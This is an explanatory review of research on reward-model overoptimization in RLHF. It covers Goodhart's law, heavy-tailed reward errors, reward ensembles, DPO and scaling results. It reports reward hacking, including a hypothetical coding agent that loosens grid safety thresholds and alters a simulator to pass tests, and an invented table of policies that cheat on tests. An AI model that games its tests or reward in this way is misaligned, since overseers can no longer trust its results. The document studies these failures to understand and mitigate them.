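The most benign kind of error is the independent, normally distributed noise behind the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If a response's score is its quality X plus noise Z, then on average a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of its lead in score is a real lead in quality. This fraction is one half when X and Z have equal variances. Averaging two independent ratings halves the noise variance and raises the fraction to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A response that scores six points above average is then expected to be four points better than average instead of three.

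The benefit for selection is smaller than this suggests, because removing noise also narrows the spread of scores, so a six-point lead becomes rarer. The best of 1,000 responses scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average. If true quality and noise have equal variances, its expected gain in true quality is 2.29 standard deviations. Halving the noise variance raises this to 2.65, and perfect ratings would raise it to 3.24.

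The fraction stays positive no matter how noisy the ratings are. More raters would therefore make optimization more efficient, but even very careless raters would not make it harmful. True reward can fall only if the error has a different distribution or depends on the quality of the response.

### Heavy tails

The shape of the error's distribution matters most at the extremes. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

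Their construction moves a little probability onto responses with huge errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million just once in 100,000 responses gives the same increase, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), the same two changes would each require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

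Kwa and colleagues also show that if true quality has a light tail, its average cannot move far when KL is close to zero. Such a policy therefore earns a huge proxy reward but is no better than the starting policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy doesn't get worse either. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL, which could still allow true quality to rise.

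Two open reward models have been tested for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found nothing that would raise the average reward much for the KL divergence required. Using its best result 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light tails in the total score suggest light tails in the error but do not prove them.

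Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues observed true quality decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, though OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy tails.

Error that averages zero at every level of quality can still cause problems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are noisy for responses within one standard deviation of the average and exact for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected quality of the selected responses tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the better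 responses in the noisy group need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but selection still cannot raise it without limit. So raters who are right on average at every level of quality may still give a poor training target if they judge some kinds of response less consistently than others.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

A stricter standard would require that no improvement in the proxy ever reduces the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions "hackable" if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, it and the true reward are unhackable, because ignoring one room never reverses a ranking. Rewarding only the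 attic makes them hackable, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

The robot either cleans a room or does not, but a language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, which makes unhackability much harder to achieve. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

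A proxy reward can rank every individual response correctly and still favour the worse of two policies. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% earns 1.2 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not avoid this problem. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is at least one proxy, neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, for which a switch that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

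Hackability alone does not make a reward unsafe to optimize, although Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". In the three-response example, fully optimizing the proxy still leads to the best response, and optimizing a proxy within ε of the true reward loses at most 2ε, even if the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, because training may never pass through the pairs of policies that the two rewards rank differently.

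*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also considers the definition too restrictive, and argues that a definition should cover only reasonable proxies and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. Its own version, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. With the starting policy as the reference, Gans's proxy is hackable (0.4 against 0.743), but the proxy in the three-response example is not. This definition corresponds to the strongest reading of Goodhart's law, that training leaves the model worse than before.

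### Capability and catastrophe

An outcome can be worse than the starting point and still be only a minor loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but not catastrophically worse. The paper proposes measuring how far an outcome falls from this no-robot baseline towards the value of a world whose state is unrelated to human preferences. By this measure, a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built.

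*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines when optimizing a proxy leads to catastrophe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximizes a proxy fixed in advance. The proxy scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent reached them. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to pass the tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent could hardly get a code change accepted.

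Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(s‖u).

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest. The safety threshold is s, and u is roughly the value obtained by optimizing an arbitrary reward. D(s‖u) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that does so with probability u. The factor 1/p appears because the designers do not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to be accurate for many possible outcomes.

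If s is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, a safe proxy needs about 4 million bits. A rater's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so comparisons alone would require at least 4 million choices, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures, since describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not those needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The information can also come from any source, including the text that a reward model learned from before it saw any comparisons.

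The theorem's most questionable condition is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. But reward models are useful because they generalize. A model that has learned that raters dislike fabricated sources can apply this to a new question. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, with perfect generalization within each group and none between groups, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

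Under these conditions, a capable enough optimizer of almost any fixed proxy does worse than a policy that knows nothing about its environment. This result applies better to agents that people judge by outcomes than to chatbots, whose raters judge the response itself. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, which does not explicitly optimize an objective while in use. They leave open whether such systems are safe.

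They also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits of information the designers can provide, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value. It does not help developers find the right pressure or guarantee that the proxy they already have will work.

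### Limiting optimization instead of closing the gap

Developers may not need to close the gap if they can stop optimization from exploiting it. In Gans's example, a penalty weight of 0.03 achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, even though the same faulty proxy makes the policy much worse without a penalty. Several methods try to prevent this exploitation, each with its own assumptions.

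A KL penalty restricts how much probability the policy can move onto rare responses. Always giving a response that had a starting probability of q produces a KL divergence of −log q nats, so a limit of 10 nats still allows the policy to always give a response that originally appeared about once in 22,000 samples. The penalty works if responses within that range are not badly overrated. With heavy-tailed errors, no KL limit above zero is tight enough to exclude badly overrated responses. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would prevent this failure but could cause another when extreme values are real. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

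Correlation between proxy and true reward supports a stronger guarantee if the penalty uses a different measure of distance. Let ρ be their correlation under the starting policy, and measure each reward's change in its own standard deviations. The proxy can be split into ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so

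true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]/ρ.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared proportional change in the responses' probabilities, weighted by starting probability. In Gans's example with λ = 0.1, the formula guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.056, and the actual rise is 0.081. With λ = 0.005, it allows a fall of up to 0.20, and the actual fall is 0.19. Unlike KL, χ² also detects the heavy-tailed trick. In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, raising the error threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces KL to almost nothing but increases χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million.

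This guarantee assumes that ρ, the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, is positive. Developers can usually measure only the proxy's correlation with rater approval. If raters like flattery and the starting policy's most flattering answers are also its least accurate, the proxy may correlate negatively with the true objective from the start. Even gentle optimization will then do harm.

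When an agent acts over many steps, small changes to individual actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues show a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective for such agents, and propose limiting how much the states the agent visits can change. Kwa and colleagues respond that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness with heavy tails.

Early stopping requires no assumption about the shape of the error, but developers have to notice when the true reward peaks. They cannot tell from the proxy reward, which keeps rising. Fresh ratings of the current policy's responses can show when approval begins to fall, but not when the true objective does, so early stopping can guard against the reward-model gap while missing the approval gap. Developers also have to check frequently, because true reward can rise along with the proxy and then suddenly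 collapse, as it did in experiments that Skalse and colleagues mention.

Pessimistic rewards lower the score of any response the reward model is unsure about. Suppose developers have an uncertainty estimate u for each response that is never smaller than the actual error, and they train on r̃ − u instead of r̃. The resulting best policy π̂ then satisfies

J*(π̂) ≥ J*(π) − 2 × (average of u over π's responses)

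for any other policy π. Compared with the 2ε bound, the worst error anywhere no longer matters, only the uncertainty about responses that a good policy would give. In Gans's example, subtracting slightly more than 0.02 from C's score is enough to make A the favourite. The difficulty lies in obtaining such an estimate. Disagreement among several reward models can reveal responses that the comparisons do not cover, but if all the models learned from raters with the same bias, they may agree on the wrong answer and report little uncertainty about it.

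Developers can also keep updating the reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and receiving feedback on its behaviour. In Gans's example, C would make up 23% of responses in new ratings collected at λ = 0.01, instead of 2%, so raters would have more chances to correct the reward model's mistake. This works only if they recognize C as the worst response.

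## Larger reward models and more preference data

Early stopping, KL penalties and pessimistic rewards are meant to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers can also try to make such responses rarer by training a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons. In experiments, both measures let the policy improve more on the true objective before optimizing the proxy stops helping, but each further gain takes many more comparisons than the last.

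### Reward models of different sizes

Most later studies build on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project to score pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. They normalized the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

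Two short formulas fit the rise and fall of the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the optimization method and the reward model. The true reward climbs more steeply when a is larger, and its gains erode sooner when b is larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, so their run with n = 60,000 tested it on new data, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

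Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·exp(a/b − 1). Squaring d converts it to KL divergence. The values below are illustrative and use a = 1.

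| b | Best-of-n peak | RL peak (nats of KL) | Gain at RL peak | RL gain back to zero (nats of KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n ≈ 6 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | n ≈ 12 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | n ≈ 43 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |
| 0.2 | n ≈ 1,400 | 2,981 | 10.9 | 22,026 |

Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. The last column shows where the policy becomes worse than it was before training, which is the outcome that the strongest version of Goodhart's law predicts. In the reinforcement learning formula, that point is always at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so a developer who slightly overshoots the peak still keeps most of the gain.

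For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could treat a as the same for all reward models, while b fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor. Larger reward models therefore had later and higher peaks, but there is still a peak whenever b is positive. If this trend continued, b would reach zero at some finite size, after which more optimization would always help. But b might also level off first. The data don't extend far enough to show which would happen, because the largest proxy was only half the size of the gold model.

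Gao and colleagues suggest that the coefficient a reflects the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and the coefficient b mainly the extremal variant. On this reading, larger reward models generalize better to text unlike their training data. The curve fits are consistent with that explanation but do not test it.

### A riddle about a sponge

One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, an ordinary case of overoptimization. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

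The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, so the gold model was wrong to score the pothole higher. But the experiment defines the gold score as the truth, so the change from sponge to pothole counts as progress. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would make the same mistake, and its answer would count as correct because the experiment leaves out the approval gap.

The labels are also unusually easy to learn because they contain no noise, whereas real raters disagree with one another and with themselves. The gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If human judgment differs from a GPT-3 reward model in ways that another GPT-3 reward model does not, the real reward-model gap will be wider than the measured one.

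### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones.

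Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data than small ones to cross the threshold, although other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their sizes and datasets. If that holds, developers can make up for a small dataset with a larger model, at least above the threshold.

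The coefficients followed no clean formula as the data grew. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model, in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. A dataset contains M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The expected gain over the starting policy is then at most

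σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms inside the brackets come from separate limits. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. Even with the exact rewards of those 2pM responses, a policy could at most pick the best one, and the best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The other limit applies however much is known about the rewards, because moving the policy K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy for which the gain comes within a constant factor of the bound, so the square root of a logarithm is the right rate of growth.

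This rate is very slow. If a developer goes from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million, the logarithm of M doubles from 9.2 to 18.4, so the ceiling set by the data rises by a factor of about √2, or 1.4. With p = 1, the full formula gives 4.5 standard deviations before and 6.2 after. Doubling the ceiling would take roughly 10¹⁶ comparisons, the fourth power of the original number. Returns diminish less quickly if few responses are relevant to each prompt. With p at 1%, the same ten-thousandfold increase raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.65, because the smaller dataset contained so little relevant data.

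The formula also implies that the policy's KL budget should grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the value of n at which best-of-n earned the most gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. The square root of M explained 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The pattern also held when the gold model's labels contained random errors, though the fits were slightly worse.

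The experiment rules out rapid growth much more firmly than it confirms the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). With error-free labels, the test did favour the square root for the two larger proxies. The fit also includes a constant that the theory lacks, and if that constant is negative, the measured gain grows proportionally faster than the factor of 1.4 implies. The peaks also depend on stopping at the best n, which the experimenters found by looking at the gold reward. A developer who cannot see the gold reward will usually achieve a smaller gain.

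Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work. Their experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy.

In their construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy assigns each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared receives the average score. Maximizing this proxy never lowers the expected true reward, and as K grows, the gain levels off but does not fall. In this model, scarce data limits how much a policy can gain but does not by itself make further optimization harmful. The harm comes from reward models that give high scores to responses for which they have little evidence, and better uncertainty estimates could prevent it without more comparisons.

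### Fresh labels during training

The theory assumes that developers choose all their comparisons in advance. In practice they can stop partway, collect judgments on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

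d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra term, b·d·log k, offsets the erosion that b measures. The term with a does not change, so if Gao and colleagues are right that a captures regressional error, new rounds of labelling do not reduce that error.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.4. Four rounds that each stop at the peak cover a total distance of 10.9 and gain a total of 5.4. A single round run to the same distance would end 2.1 below the starting policy.

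These figures assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues state both assumptions but do not test them. The first could fail if the policy's responses become so alike that comparisons between them carry little information. The formula also gives unlimited gains as k grows, because its slope is infinite at the origin, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down once rounds become short enough.

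Fresh labels might help more than a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, and that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

### Several reward models at once

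If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and distrust any response on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed. They then combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

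Suppose all five reward models give response A a score of 1, while four give response B 0.8 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 3. B has the higher mean, 1.24, so a policy trained on the mean would learn the fifth model's mistake. Ranking by the lowest score favours A, at 1 against 0.8. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favours A, because it lowers B to 0.85 and leaves A at 1.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either of the cautious methods, even with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among raters. Optimizing the ensemble's mean reward did lead to overoptimization on those labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced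 overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large and reduced performance considerably. Ensembles added to the gains from larger models and more data, but their benefit levelled off at four or five members.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons by human raters. The study pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each pretrained model. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to choose the best of 16 responses, they picked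 different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate one another's choices. Both patterns persisted at the larger sizes.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the outputs chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons scored the outputs, which may have inflated these win rates. Scoring with a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons showed more overoptimization in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

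The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a text with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Every member of the ensembles scored these features highly.

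Lists appeared about equally often in the answers that raters preferred and in those they rejected, so an overall preference for lists among raters can't explain the shift. The reward models independently made the same mistake. Summary length is a less clear case, because raters did slightly prefer longer summaries and training exaggerated that preference. In both cases, the reward models agreed most where the comparisons gave them the least guidance. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary, where every member may extrapolate in the same direction.

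The two studies may have reached different conclusions because of their labels. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on labels from another reward model and evaluated them against that same model, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific changes in the text that would not show up in any reward score.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which addresses reward hacking with a reward model built from several expert networks, reviews alternatives that need less. Some give a single network several scoring layers, others fine-tune small sets of added parameters, and others average the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. All of these save compute by sharing more between the members, but Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence suggests that sharing parts leads members to make the same mistakes.

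### Training on comparisons directly

Methods that skip the separate reward model start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ. Solving it for the reward gives

r = λ log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can treat the policy's own probabilities as rewards and fit them to the raters' choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind.

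*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al.) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven penalty weights, and GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well.

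Larger models overoptimized less here too. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization, so other features must have contributed. One network serves as both reward model and policy in these methods, so it is impossible to tell which role benefited from the extra parameters.

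Comparisons can fail to determine which policy training produces. Suppose raters compare responses A and B twice and each wins once, while nobody sees response C. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives C and gives A and B equally rarely. In a toy environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

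### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Average accuracy can hide rare but serious errors, and it does not show how quickly a policy will learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper measures this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3.

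Suppose a policy starts by giving responses A and B about half the time each and C almost never, and that A is the best response and C the worst. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and −1. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0.5, wrongly placing C above B. The first model barely distinguishes A from B, which make up nearly all of the policy's initial responses, so its reward variance is about 40,000 times smaller than the second model's. Other things being equal, this makes the minimum training time about 34 times longer.

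Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found cases where training on a proxy gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy spread its scores more widely. Accuracy still matters, since an inaccurate reward model is more open to reward hacking. Their theorems concern the speed of learning. An inaccurate reward model that speeds up learning may give better results in a short training run but worse results in a long one.

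Benchmark results also suggest that a higher-scoring reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the leading reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse policies after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, also tested reward models by training policies with them. Six reward models that were well matched to the policy and its training prompts had benchmark scores between 59.9 and 68.7, but the policies trained with them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on the tests used to compare them. Reward models that did not match the policy or its prompts could score highly on the benchmark and select well in best-of-n, but they produced worse policies in reinforcement learning.

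Accuracy may still matter. The six reward models differ by less than nine points, and all of them may have been good enough to guide training. Best-of-n is also less demanding, because the reward model only has to rank responses from the starting policy, while in reinforcement learning it has to keep giving useful scores as the responses change. But a developer who uses a more accurate reward model cannot assume that the trained policy will improve by a similar amount. Rafailov and colleagues found the same weak relationship in methods without a separate reward model. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the comparisons had no discernible relation to output quality.

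### The case for scaling

Optimists can point to consistent results from larger models and more preference data. Overoptimization was milder with larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and with the larger models that Rafailov and colleagues trained directly on comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of separately pretrained reward models in reinforcement learning, the scores from their larger judge fell only with the smallest reward models. More preference data helped in every experiment that tested it.

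The formula for reinforcement learning strengthens this case. The peak's distance depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest reduction in b moves the peak much farther out. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak lies near 3,000 nats, while most of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150. If training stops before the peak, the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward could keep growing without making the policy worse.

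A larger reward model alone may not bring b that low. At b = 0.2 the peak gain would be 10.9 standard deviations, but Aouad and colleagues' bound allows a gain of at most 4.9 from the 90,000 comparisons Gao and colleagues trained on. If both results hold and a stays at 1, b cannot fall much below 0.25 without more data, and the amount needed grows very quickly as b falls.

A large reward model might escape this limit because the bound accounts only for information from the comparisons. The model has also learned a good deal about what people find helpful or true from pretraining on a vast amount of text, and the theory excludes that knowledge by assuming that rewards are independent. None of the experiments shows how much this knowledge contributes at the scale of today's leading systems. The largest proxy in Aouad and colleagues' tests had 4 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues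 say they lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion.

Because of knowledge from pretraining, model size and preference data could also have opposite effects. A large reward model trained on few comparisons might rank "sponge" above "pothole" because the riddle was in its pretraining data. After a million comparisons from a judge that prefers "pothole", it would probably learn the judge's preference. The reward-model gap would shrink, but the policy would get worse on that question.

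## Larger policies trained on an imperfect reward

Developers also scale up the policy, sometimes without improving the reward it trains on. A more capable policy might exploit the reward's errors more, because it can find errors that a weaker policy would miss. It might also exploit them less, because it starts with better answers and can earn more of the reward by answering well.

A calculation shows how both effects can operate at once. Suppose a policy earns one unit of reward for passing a test and cheats only when its honest attempt fails. The table below compares three policies of increasing size. The figures in the first two columns are invented, and the other two columns follow from them.

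| Policy | Solves the task honestly | Cheats after failing | Cheating rate, ordinary tasks | Cheating rate, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |

As policies get larger, cheating on ordinary tasks rises and then almost disappears, while cheating on impossible tasks, where every honest attempt fails, only rises. Tests of the same three policies could therefore support opposite conclusions about the effect of size, depending on which tasks they use. If cheating earned a higher reward than an honest solution, a policy that maximized reward would cheat whenever it could, however capable it was of solving the task honestly.

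### Small agents with hand-written rewards

The best-known evidence that greater capability widens the gap to the true objective comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these simulations and tracked the true reward separately. Within each simulation, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

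As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those it dropped suddenly at a particular size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective was mainly short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which were more numerous, never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

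Sudden drops make small models a poor guide to larger ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tried separated bad policies from acceptable ones less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where guessing would achieve 50%.

Larger networks did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Under another Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training reduced the true reward but larger networks did not.

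These results apply only partly to RLHF. A larger language model begins RLHF with better behaviour, but these agents learned from scratch, so size could only help them pursue the proxy. One of the five failures also depends on whose objective counts as true. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as a loss because they considered a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

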